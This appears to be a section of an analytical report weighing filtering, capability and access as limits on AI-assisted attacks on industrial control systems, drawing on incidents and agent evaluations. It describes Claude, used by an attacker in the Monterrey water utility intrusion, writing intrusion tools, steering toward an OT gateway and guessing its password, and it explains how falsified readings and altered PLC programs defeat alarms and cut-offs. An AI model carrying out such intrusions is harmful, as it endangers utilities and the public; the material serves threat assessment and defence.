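The argument that filtering is the lesser limit has four premises:

1. An attacker must reach the equipment, and text from a model does not supply that.
2. Controlling a controller is not the same as controlling the process.
3. Models fail at these stages even when no filter stops them.
4. Filters remove little that attackers cannot get elsewhere.

Therefore capability and access, and not filtering, are the main limits on physical harm.

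Premise 1 is about *a*. An attacker needs some route to the equipment, but getting one can be easy, so the argument holds only if *a* is low for the targets attackers would choose. The intruder in the Mexican case apparently never reached the control systems, while the US warning concerned controllers that were already exposed.

Premise 2 is about the part of c that depends on the plant. Someone who can start the town's pump still has to deal with the PLC's next scan, the float switch and the operator. The headline of Help Net Security's article on ZionSiphon made a similar point, that not knowing how stops attackers from wrecking plants. Some of these obstacles are gaps in knowledge, which a model might fill, and others are hardware, which its answers can't bypass. Only the gaps in knowledge support the conclusion that capability is the limit.

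Premise 3 is about the part of c that depends on the model. It must specify that no filter intervenes, because a model that fails by refusing is evidence that filtering matters. Results so far are mixed. IIoT World reports that when Jimmy Wylie, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, used AI to try to recreate a known piece of industrial malware, the work went faster but still required an expert. Help Net Security reports that AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory met all eight attack objectives the company had set.

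Premise 4 concerns how much f matters when attackers can use something else, so it depends on the best alternative available to them. Yeni Şafak reported a wide gap in the Frenos test between the leading commercial models and the best open-weight one, so a filter on the leading models could still deny attackers some help, at least with planning.

The premises support the conclusion that filtering is not the main limit in two separate ways. If premise 4 is true in a strong form, removing filters would change little, so something else must be limiting harm. If premise 4 is false but the first three hold, filtering may prevent many attacks and still rank below access and capability, as in the first case of the example. The full conclusion is more fragile because it requires both capability and access to outrank filtering. With c at 0.3, access is still the largest limit, but capability no longer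 outranks filtering. If a also rose to 0.5, the factors would be 5 for filtering, 3.3 for capability and 2 for access, making filtering the largest limit.

### Limits that multiply and change order

Even if capability and access are the larger limits today, filtering still matters because the limits multiply. In the first case of the example, removing the filter would increase the number of attacks fivefold, although filtering is the smallest limit.

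The number of attacks a filter prevents also grows as the other barriers weaken. In the simple version of the example, where blocked attackers give up, the filter prevents 0.4 attacks a year when c is 0.01 and 12 a year when c is 0.3. A filter that has prevented almost no attacks could therefore prevent many later without being improved.

The order of the limits may also change quickly. In the example, c has to double only a little more than four times before capability becomes a smaller limit than filtering, and c might rise in jumps. According to the simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study, AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits in attacks on large infrastructure, but a model able to solve every task in the study's benchmarks probably could.

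Developers have to decide on safeguards before they know when such a change will come, and they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The model can also become more useful after release, as Qwen3.5 did in CritBench once it had specialised tools.

Even if the ranking helps show where protection is most valuable now, as a supporter of the claim can reply, it doesn't settle where to spend the next dollar. Halving f, a or c halves the expected number of attacks, so the best buy is whichever is cheapest to halve. But separating a plant's controllers from the internet also stops attackers who don't use AI, while a filter affects only people who ask that model for help.

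## Reaching the equipment: network and physical access

The argument's first premise is that an attacker must reach the equipment, and that text from a model does not provide a way to do so. How much protection this gives depends on how the equipment can be reached. The PLC on the town's tank might have its own modem and accept connections from anyone on the internet. It might instead be behind the utility's office network, which an attacker would have to break into first. If no network connects the PLC to the outside, an attacker needs something that people carry or send across the gap, such as a technician's laptop, a USB drive or a supplier's update. Finally, the PLC may accept changes only from someone standing in front of it.

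Operators are sometimes wrong about which of these describes their own plant. In Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026), Xu Zou of the security company Palo Alto Networks says many organisations still treat OT as isolated and start defending it only at the plant floor.

### Equipment open to the internet

If a controller accepts connections from anyone on the internet, an attacker only has to find it. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory reported that scans in 2024 identified about 19.6 million exposed OT devices and services, more than four times the 2023 figure. Help Net Security reports that these shared 1.77 million internet addresses, only 42% more than in 2023. Each address had an average of eleven devices or services, so the scans probably counted many machines several times. Some of the most common products manage heating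 and ventilation in buildings, so the total is a poor guide to the number of exposed pumps and breakers.

Attackers have used this route without any reported help from AI. The main recent example comes from *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI and other US agencies published on April 7 and updated on July 22. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs in water and wastewater, energy and local government. The attackers used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to badly configured controllers over the internet. They changed the controllers' programs and falsified readings on operators' screens. Some victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

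The agencies had at first named only Rockwell Automation controllers in the campaign, but in their July update they added controllers made by Schneider Electric and Siemens. They also reported that some changes had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a process could become unsafe without an alarm alerting the operators.

In an earlier and simpler campaign, which began in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. CISA (2023) reported that the attackers used default passwords on PLCs exposed to the internet. The Iranian groups may have used AI in ways that nobody has reported. But if a default password is enough, an attacker can get in without a model, so a model can't provide much uplift at this stage.

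CISA's warning about AI-generated scripts concerns different activity from the Iranian campaign, although Siemens controllers are among the targets of both. CISA (2026) did not mention AI when it announced the July update on the Iranian campaign. The warning is in the National Security Agency's (NSA's) *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies co-wrote. The NSA (2026) released it on August 19.

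According to this advisory, attackers are using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in Siemens controllers and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. They find exposed controllers through internet scanning services. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

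The NSA and its partners say that AI is "dramatically" reducing the expertise and time needed to write working tools of this kind. They do not name the attackers, say how many sites were affected or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The advisory is good evidence that attackers are using models against exposed controllers, but weaker evidence of how much the models help them.

A more capable model would probably not help much in finding exposed devices, because public scanning services already list them. It could help more once an attacker has such a list, by adapting scripts to unfamiliar brands and fixing them when they fail, which could let one person try many more sites. It could not connect to a PLC that the owner has taken off the internet.

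For attackers who choose only exposed and unprotected controllers, *a* is close to 1, so only capability and filtering still limit them. In the first case of the invented example, raising *a* from 0.05 to 1 increases the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 2 a year. An attacker who wants to damage one particular refinery can't choose targets this way, so access may still be the main obstacle.

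### Entry points in the SANS survey

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked industrial organisations about AI threats in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) gives the share of respondents who named each of these as an initial entry point for attacks:

| Entry point | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reachable from the internet | 33% | 44% |
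| Supply chain | 21% | 30% |
| Removable media | 15% | 24% |

Internet-reachable devices had the largest rise in percentage points, while removable media had the largest relative rise. These figures are respondents' reports, not measured attacks. The increases could reflect more break-ins, better detection, a different mix of respondents or greater awareness after a year of official warnings. Help Net Security does not give the number of respondents, so it is also hard to know how much of the change is due to chance.

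The survey's findings about AI are less reliable than those about entry points. In the past year, 58% of respondents had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection, yet only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. The survey also found that 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed devices, but this doesn't show that AI was involved, since ordinary software can scan the internet too. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, argues that because of AI-enabled scanning, obscurity no longer protects devices. He also found that the entry points were largely the same as in 2025, but that attacks had become faster, more numerous and harder to notice.

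### Equipment behind an office network

Attackers more often reach OT through the office network than through directly exposed equipment. In the report by Palo Alto Networks and its partners, over 70% of attacks on OT began in IT systems. The partners also studied 27 publicly disclosed incidents from 2000 to 2022 and found that the early phase lasted 185 days on average, which gives defenders time to notice an intruder if they are looking for one.

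The first premise is weaker here because a model can help an attacker get through an office network, which is ordinary computer intrusion. The premise's wording also suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent with a foothold in the office network can look for a route to the control network on its own.

Attackers can also get access from other groups. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that in 2025 Dragos observed a group it calls Sylvanite breaking into industrial organisations through their internet-facing systems and handing the access to others. Another group, Kamacite, has long prepared access for the group behind the 2015 and 2016 power cuts in Ukraine. An attacker with such a partner doesn't need a model to get in, but may have more use for one later in the attack.

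The office and the plant sometimes share logins, so an intruder who steals a password in one can use it in the other. In a separate 2026 SANS survey of nearly 700 people who work with industrial systems or their security, 34% of respondents' organisations had had an incident in the past year, up from 22%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), compromise of shared IT and OT credentials tied with ransomware as the most common type, at 31%.

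A better model could help an intruder search the office network faster and find a link to the plant that the intruder would have missed. If there is no link, the model cannot provide one, and if there is, a strong password or a second login factor can still block access.

### The Monterrey water utility intrusion

In January 2026 an attacker used commercial AI models inside the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and tried to get from there into the utility's industrial systems. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, which the cybersecurity company Gambit Security uncovered.

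Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims and blamed a small group of people. The attackers stole personal records, including 195 million identities and tax records. Nobody has publicly identified them. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the water utility, and Dragos counted 11 government organisations and the utility as victims in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

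Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artifacts from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Anthropic's Claude planned the work and wrote, tested and revised the tools, and Dragos describes it as the main technical executor. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. The largest tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program for use inside a compromised network. The program relied on publicly known techniques, but Claude kept improving it based on the results, which Dragos estimates cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

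After getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running a gateway, which passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems. Claude still recognised the gateway's importance and recommended it as a priority target.

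The gateway had a login page with a single password. Claude studied the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of possible passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had breached the operational technology (OT) or gained any view of its operation. That finding appears to rest largely on the attacker's own files, so it is less certain than one based on full records from the control network.

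The office network's defences had already failed when Claude found the gateway. Not knowing industrial systems might once have kept the attacker away from the plant, but Claude supplied the missing knowledge within hours. Content filtering did not prevent the intrusion, although Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic later banned the accounts.

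The gateway's password stopped the attacker, so the limit in this case was access. A password is a fairly weak barrier. The attacker gave up after two rounds and had other things to steal, so the case doesn't show whether it would have stopped someone determined to reach the pumps. Dragos calls the route Claude developed "viable", which seems too strong, because the login never worked. The attacker didn't get far enough to show whether the gateway would have allowed control of a pump, or whether the attacker and Claude would have known what to do with one.

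### New capability or greater visibility

Dragos concludes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make OT more visible to attackers already inside an office network. It says it has not observed attackers using AI as autonomously as some public discussion suggests. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, broadly agrees in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). It says AI is lowering the barrier to targeting OT by putting existing techniques into use faster, but has not introduced new ones "yet".

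Dragos sells OT security, and its page for the Monterrey report also advertises its monitoring platform. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its advice that plants need more detection inside their industrial networks, though the advice may well be right. Its claim that AI has added no new industrial capability deserves more trust, because a security company has little to gain from playing down a threat.

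The claim is consistent with the August advisory, in which the NSA and its partners say that AI sharply reduces the expertise needed to attack industrial systems. The scripts in the advisory used public information and known weaknesses, so the model may have added nothing new to the field and still given a particular attacker something they could not have made alone.

Greater visibility mainly affects *N*, the number of attempts. As Dragos points out, far more attackers work on IT than on OT, so even a small share of them turning to industrial equipment could matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of industrial organisations. If 100 of them look for a way through to the equipment and 5% succeed, five reach it. If AI leads another 400 to look, but they are less persistent and only 2% succeed, eight more reach it, making 13 in all.

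In this example, the number of attackers who get past the access barrier more than doubles, even though the barrier looks stronger because the share of attempts that reach the equipment falls from 5% to 2.6%. A case like Monterrey can therefore be a sign of growing danger even though access stopped the attack.

### Separated equipment: laptops, removable media and suppliers

Even a plant with no outside network connection needs software updates and new controller programs. Technicians bring them in on USB drives and laptops, and suppliers send them on their own media. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named removable media, a category that covers all three, as an entry point.

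A more capable model could help an attacker write malware with fewer mistakes, or messages that a supplier's engineer would find convincing. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to Help Net Security, Kamacite held long conversations with engineering and vendor staff in Europe using the industry's own terms. The article does not mention AI in this campaign, but a language model could let attackers hold such conversations with much less effort.

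Attackers can also use cloned voices to deceive plant staff. Help Net Security reports that one in five respondents in the AI survey had encountered deepfakes in attempts to deceive site staff. Plants often approve field changes or after-hours remote access by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice. If the town's utility works this way, a good imitation of its engineer could be enough to persuade staff to open a connection. Requiring staff to call back on a known number would defeat the imitation, however good the model was.

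The model still can't carry a drive into the plant, and separation also deprives an agent of feedback, one of its main advantages. In Monterrey, Claude could keep revising its tools because each attempt returned a result. Malware on a USB drive often can't report back from a separated plant, so it has to work on equipment that its developer may never have seen. ZionSiphon's developer, for example, would have had little chance to correct the malware's faulty target check from outside. Attackers can reduce the problem by testing on a copy of the equipment, if they can get one.

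Some plants are weakening this separation by connecting AI to their own controls. In the same survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the deployments in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. An attacker who compromised such a service might reach the equipment by a route that the plant's network diagrams don't show. Hoffman recommends that the controls reject values outside the equipment's limits and that a person approve safety-related changes.

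Contractors can create a similar gap. The NSA and its partners warn that owners who use outside firms to maintain their PLCs may not realise that the firms' remote access has left their plants exposed. Those plants should be counted as exposed even if their owners believe otherwise.

### Equipment that needs a person on site

Some PLCs have a physical switch that controls whether anyone can change them remotely. The FBI and its partners advise operators to keep it in the "run" position, which prevents remote modification, and to move it only to install updates. A remote attacker can't turn the switch by hand, however skilled they are at writing software.

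The switch protects the PLC only if people use it correctly. Turning it to "run" locks in whatever program the PLC already holds, so the agencies tell operators to check first whether an attacker has altered the program. A utility with dozens of remote tanks would have to send someone out for every change, which gives staff a reason to leave the switch in the position that allows remote work. If they do, the tank's protection depends on how secure its network connection is.

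A model could help an outsider deceive or recruit someone at the site, but that person would still have to act. The first premise gives no protection against people who already have access. A technician who maintains the town's PLC can reach it any day, and probably knows it well enough that a model would mainly save time. A cleaner with a key to the pump house has access but lacks the knowledge, so a model could help them much more. But insiders can attack only the sites they can enter, while someone who finds exposed controllers over the internet can try hundreds.

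## From a compromised controller to physical damage

An intruder who reaches the town's PLC over the internet may be able to change what it does. The argument's second premise is that controlling a controller is not the same as controlling the physical process. The tank overflows only if the change lasts long enough and nothing reverses or contains it in the meantime.

### What a false command has to get past

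The first obstacle is the PLC's program, which may overwrite a false command to the pump on its next scan. This doesn't help if the intruder can alter the program, as the Iranian-affiliated group did at American sites in 2026. Control systems also check the values operators enter against the equipment's specifications. Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute wants plants to apply the same check to values from AI systems and to limit how fast a value can change, Help Net Security reports. If these checks run in the compromised controller, they protect the plant better against a bad value than against an intruder who can rewrite the program.

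Physical processes also take time. A tank fills over minutes or hours, and a closed freezer stays cold for a while after its cooling stops. An attacker therefore has to keep the wrong setting in place while staff have a chance to notice it and switch to manual control. Electricity customers, by contrast, lose power the moment a breaker opens, although staff can often restore it quickly once they reach the breaker.

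If the staff respond too late, the safety system may still stop the process. How much the owner loses then depends on spare equipment. A utility with a second pump, a stored copy of the PLC's program and another tank nearby can keep supplying the town while it repairs the first tank.

### Forty minutes at the water tank

Suppose the tank is 50% full when an intruder who controls the PLC starts the pump and keeps it running. The level rises by one percentage point a minute. The pump would normally stop at about 70%. An alarm sounds at 75%, and at 90% the independent float switch near the rim disconnects the pump.

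The time to each limit is the remaining distance divided by the rate of rise. Staff have (75 − 50) / 1 = 25 minutes before the alarm and (90 − 75) / 1 = 15 more before the cut-off acts. If the cut-off failed, the tank would overflow 10 minutes later. An operator watching the screen could notice at 70% that the pump hasn't stopped. If nobody is watching and the nearest technician lives 20 minutes away, the cut-off will act before the technician arrives. The town can then use the water in the nearly full tank while staff find the fault.

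An attack that began at 69% would leave only six minutes before the alarm but still 15 after it, because the pump can't fill the tank any faster. If the intruder also falsified the level reading, an alarm calculated from that reading would never sound, and all 40 minutes could pass without a warning. The float switch would still work, because it responds directly to the water.

For the same reason, nobody should be able to change the cut-off through the controller it is meant to back up. If the 90% limit is a number in the PLC's memory, an intruder who controls the PLC can raise it to a level the tank never reaches. A single intrusion then disables the control, the alarm and the last protection. Suppose one attack in ten gains full control of the PLC, and a separate float switch fails one time in 100. If the staff don't intervene, one attack in 1,000 would overflow the tank. If the limit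 were stored in the PLC instead, one attack in ten would. A second controller for the cut-off helps much less if the same engineering workstation can reprogram both.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Claroty demonstrated part of this problem on a real refrigeration controller. Once compromised, the controller could turn off the cooling while giving false temperature readings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Staff would need a thermometer independent of the controller to notice.

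A high-level cut-off protects only against overfilling. If the intruder stops the pump and the level falls by one point a minute, the tank is empty in 50 minutes and the float switch never acts. Safety systems usually make a process safe by stopping it, so they protect people and equipment better than they protect supply. An attacker who wants only an interruption may get one by tripping the safety system. Help Net Security describes such a trip as possible if someone compromises an AI service that can write to a plant's controls and sends a value the equipment can't handle.

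### Stuxnet, the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton

Stuxnet's makers had to defeat several of these protections at once. They wanted to damage centrifuges at Natanz without the staff realising why, so the operators' screens had to keep showing normal values while the machines wore out. This took the years of data-gathering and, according to press reports, tests on centrifuges of the same type. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges as a result, though the plant went on enriching uranium.

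The attackers who cut power in Ukraine on December 23, 2015 needed less knowledge of physics. They spent six months or more inside the networks of three electricity distributors, learning how the operators worked, and then used the distributors' own control systems to open breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power. The control systems were built to open breakers, so the attackers had no safety limit to defeat. They also wiped computers and disabled communication equipment to slow the recovery. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

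A second attack, in December 2016, was technically more advanced but caused a shorter power cut. The attackers used malware written to operate substation equipment automatically, and it cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment during a fault, so that the grid would be exposed to damage when staff restored power by hand. In his account, this failed because of mistakes in the malware, so the attackers interrupted power but did not cause the damage they intended.

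In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They had reportedly been in the company's network since 2014 and developed malware, later named Triton, for the exact model of safety controller the plant used. A physical key on these controllers could have blocked the reprogramming, but it had reportedly been left in the position that allows it. The attack caused no known damage or injury. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, it triggered two emergency shutdowns, which led to its discovery. The attackers' final aim is unknown. Even with the safety system disabled, they would have had to push the process itself into a dangerous state to cause damage, and that takes different knowledge from reprogramming a safety controller.

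### Poland on December 29, 2025

The attacks on Poland's energy sector show how similar access can have quite different effects. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant, all on one day of snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska describes the attacks as purely destructive, compares them to arson and links them to a group that analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them to a different group, with moderate confidence.

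The attackers ruined the controllers that grid operators use to supervise each wind and solar farm. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. It also says that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network as early as March 2025 and showed particular interest in its industrial automation, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were behind the later activity. Despite this earlier activity, the final attack was an attempt to destroy data on the plant's computers. Security software detected the malware and stopped it on more than 100 machines.

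The attackers did interrupt a physical process at a smaller plant, which heats about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a week of reconnaissance in the plant's control network. On December 29 the attackers stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine shut down, and so did the system that treats water for the plant's own use. At about 7:30 a.m., staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers' activity in the network continued for more than two and a half hours after that. No customer lost heat or electricity.

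The staff did this without knowing they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the staff at first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. Backups and practised operators help against an attack in much the same way as they help against a mistake. The attackers also failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete, CERT Polska thinks.

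According to CERT Polska, a language model probably wrote part of a script that destroyed files at the manufacturer. The script's method seems to have been chosen for speed, but it was much slower than overwriting the files completely. The model may have saved its user some work, but it had no reported role in stopping the turbine.

### The scholarly case that such attacks are hard

Two academic papers support the second premise. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet is evidence against the idea that the internet gives weak actors an advantage over strong ones. He argued that such weapons are so complex to build that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume, and that the states able to build them are mostly powerful already. On this view, a small group with a clever program would still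 lack the intelligence services, engineers and test equipment behind Stuxnet.

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), asked why people describe attacks on industrial systems as both easy and impossible. They argued that taking over a device can be easy, because many devices have little built-in security, but using it to cause a chosen effect requires "process comprehension". The attacker has to work out what the plant does, which device controls which part of it and what each value means. An intruder in the town's PLC might find the number 50 in its memory and not know whether it is a water level, a pressure or a motor speed.

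A language model might help with this by reading manuals and diagrams and suggesting what an unlabelled number means, just as Claude picked out the gateway in Monterrey. But some of the relevant facts may not be in any document. If a technician replaced the float switch last spring and never updated the drawings, a model that relies on them will be wrong about the switch.

Both papers' arguments are strongest for attacks with a precise aim. Stuxnet is also close to the hardest case, because its makers wanted to damage a single chosen plant, with no direct internet connection, in secret over a long period. An attacker who will accept any plant, any visible damage and immediate discovery has a much easier task, so Lindsay's conclusion may not apply to them.

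### The French refrigeration attack

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France. *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says most were supermarkets, but the attackers also hit small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Food losses were estimated at tens of millions of euros, and French officials counted at least 15 fires.

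The attackers needed little process comprehension because the equipment already had a function that heats it. Clubic's *Des pirates ont fait chauffer les frigos de supermarchés* explains that the controllers run a defrost cycle to melt ice, for example two hours a day. The attackers reportedly ran it continuously. Any separate protection the shops had did not keep the food cold. The same function was available at many sites, so the attackers did not have to study each shop as Stuxnet's makers studied Natanz.

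Clubic reports that shops where the attack began around midnight apparently lost everything affected, while those hit later may have saved part of their stock. One supermarket in Alsace lost an estimated €220,000. Fires were much rarer than spoiled food. If each of the 15 fires was at a different site, about 2% of sites had one. In the first days, the owner of the Intermarché chain had received reports of smoke at its shops but none of fire, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*.

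Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy to carry out. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received updates. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026) reports that a scan by the company IPinfo a few days before the attack found 1,331 Danfoss refrigeration dashboards in France open to the internet. Of these, 85% ran software with known flaws, though this doesn't establish how the attackers got in.

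The attackers may still have had plenty of practice. On November 9, France blamed the attacks on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reports the French finding that this unit had surveyed industrial systems on a massive scale in April 2026 and had possessed scripts for controlling other manufacturers' equipment since June 2024. An attack that was easy for such a unit could be difficult for a beginner. Iranian officials disputed the attribution, calling it "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Lazzaroni's *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (2026) reports that two pro-Russian groups had claimed the attacks five days before the French announcement,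 but notes that nobody had shown they were responsible.

In early November, attackers again raised the temperature of refrigeration units, this time at French blood banks, but staff noticed quickly and corrected it, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026). The Straits Times adds that employees had to move some of the blood to other cold storage. The supermarkets had the same kind of process, but at many of them nobody saw the temperature in time. Alert staff and spare refrigerators seem to have protected the blood, and neither depends on how much the attacker knows about refrigeration.

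Simple attacks have had milder effects elsewhere. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hackers also targeted equipment at several small French hydroelectric plants, and that officials described the disruption as moderate. In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers targeted water facilities in at least seven US states, and The Straits Times' *Hackers hit French supermarkets in attack disabling fridges* reports that they degraded operations in some cases.

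The French case is a serious exception to the second premise, because in those shops an attacker who controlled the controller very nearly controlled the process. The premise holds where a plant has independent protections and people who can intervene, or where the attacker wants an effect that the equipment doesn't offer as an ordinary function. Where it fails, an attack can succeed without much knowledge from a model. The French attack came amid speculation about AI-powered attacks, but France based its attribution to Iran on the attackers' infrastructure, their methods and traces of Farsi.

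### From nuisance to mass casualties

Physical conversion is easier or harder depending on the harm the attacker wants. The known attacks fall roughly into a scale:

| Consequence | Example | Main obstacle after gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Polish wind and solar farms lose contact with grid operators | Few, if the attacker only wants to disable equipment |
| Interruption | Ukrainian power cuts; turbine at the smaller Polish plant | Staff who restore service by hand or from backups |
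| Damaged equipment or goods | Natanz centrifuges; French food and refrigeration units | Safety limits, and the time the wrong setting has to last |
| Mass casualties | No publicly known case | Several independent protections at a hazardous site |

The difficulty doesn't rise evenly along this scale. The Ukrainian attackers prepared for months to cause an interruption, while the French attack reached the third level with a built-in function. Damaging food is easier than damaging a turbine, which usually has its own protection against excessive speed. Causing many deaths directly would require a process that holds something dangerous, such as a toxic gas or a flammable liquid under pressure. The attacker would have to push the process past its limits and defeat the safety system meant for that event before staff could shut down the plant or people could leave. Triton's developers got into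 a plant's safety system but caused only shutdowns.

In the earlier formula, c is the chance of taking over a controller (t) multiplied by the chance that control leads to the harm in question (h), so c = t × h, with a different h for each level of the scale. Suppose t is 0.2, and h is 0.5 for an interruption and 0.01 for damage to protected equipment. Then c is 0.1 for an interruption and 0.002 for damage. A model that helps only with the takeover and doubles t doubles both figures. A model that explains the process might raise h for damage from 0.01 to 0.05 but change it little for interruptions, which take less understanding of the process to cause. Protective hardware would still cap h, as it caps c.

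A long interruption can also kill people. If half a million customers in Poland lost heating during a snowstorm, some could die even if the attacker never touched a safety system. The attacker would have to keep the heating off while staff tried to restore it, and sabotaging communication equipment, as happened in Ukraine and Poland, makes restoration harder. The damage also depends on how many sites are hit. Poland could have lost all 30 farms without destabilising its grid, but attackers in France reached about 700 sites in one night. Those sites shared a few types of old controller, and an electricity system with similarly uniform equipment would have less spare capacity if many of its plants failed together.

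## What AI agents have done in industrial tests

The argument's third premise is that models fail at the industrial stages of an attack even when no filter stops them. Real incidents are a poor test of this. In Monterrey, for example, a password kept Claude out of the gateway, so the incident didn't show what it could have done with a pump. In a laboratory, researchers can give an agent access to a controller and record what it does.

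### Cooling Tower

The UK's AISI tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack and defence exercises. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company's office network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial system.

In April 2026 AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on both ranges. It was the first model to finish the office range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the result does not necessarily mean it is bad at attacking operational technology. In the earlier formula, this is a failure of access (*a*), not of the technical work that follows (*c*).

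A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This checkpoint finished the office range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the office range in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one success is enough to refute the claim that models can't get through such a cyber range. The April result was out of date within weeks, even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

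The conditions favoured the agent. AISI told it to attack, gave it initial access to the network and let it process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt in the April tests. Nobody defended the network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, it failed in seven attempts out of ten. The completion rate covers the office and industrial parts together, so it doesn't measure how well the agent handled the controllers once it reached them.

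### A real controller and a simulated process

PLCBench, which a team from two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol published in August 2026, tests agents that can already reach a PLC. It is a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which a real PLC controls a simulated physical process. Ten times a second, a computer calculates the simulated levels or temperatures and sends them to the PLC as sensor readings. The PLC runs its program and returns commands for the pumps or heaters, and the computer calculates their effect. The PLC's network traffic is also real, but an attack cannot cause a physical accident such as a tank overflowing.

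Zhou and colleagues paired each of four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers with four processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks. Five models attempted every pairing three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run had a limit of 100 actions and one hour, and the average run took about half an hour.

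The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and a limited view of the process measurements. It could write and run programs and use public software libraries for communicating with industrial equipment. The researchers withheld the PLC's program, how it communicates and what the values in its memory mean. They gave the agent no method of attack, but did give it some general advice, such as to change one thing at a time and check whether the process responded.

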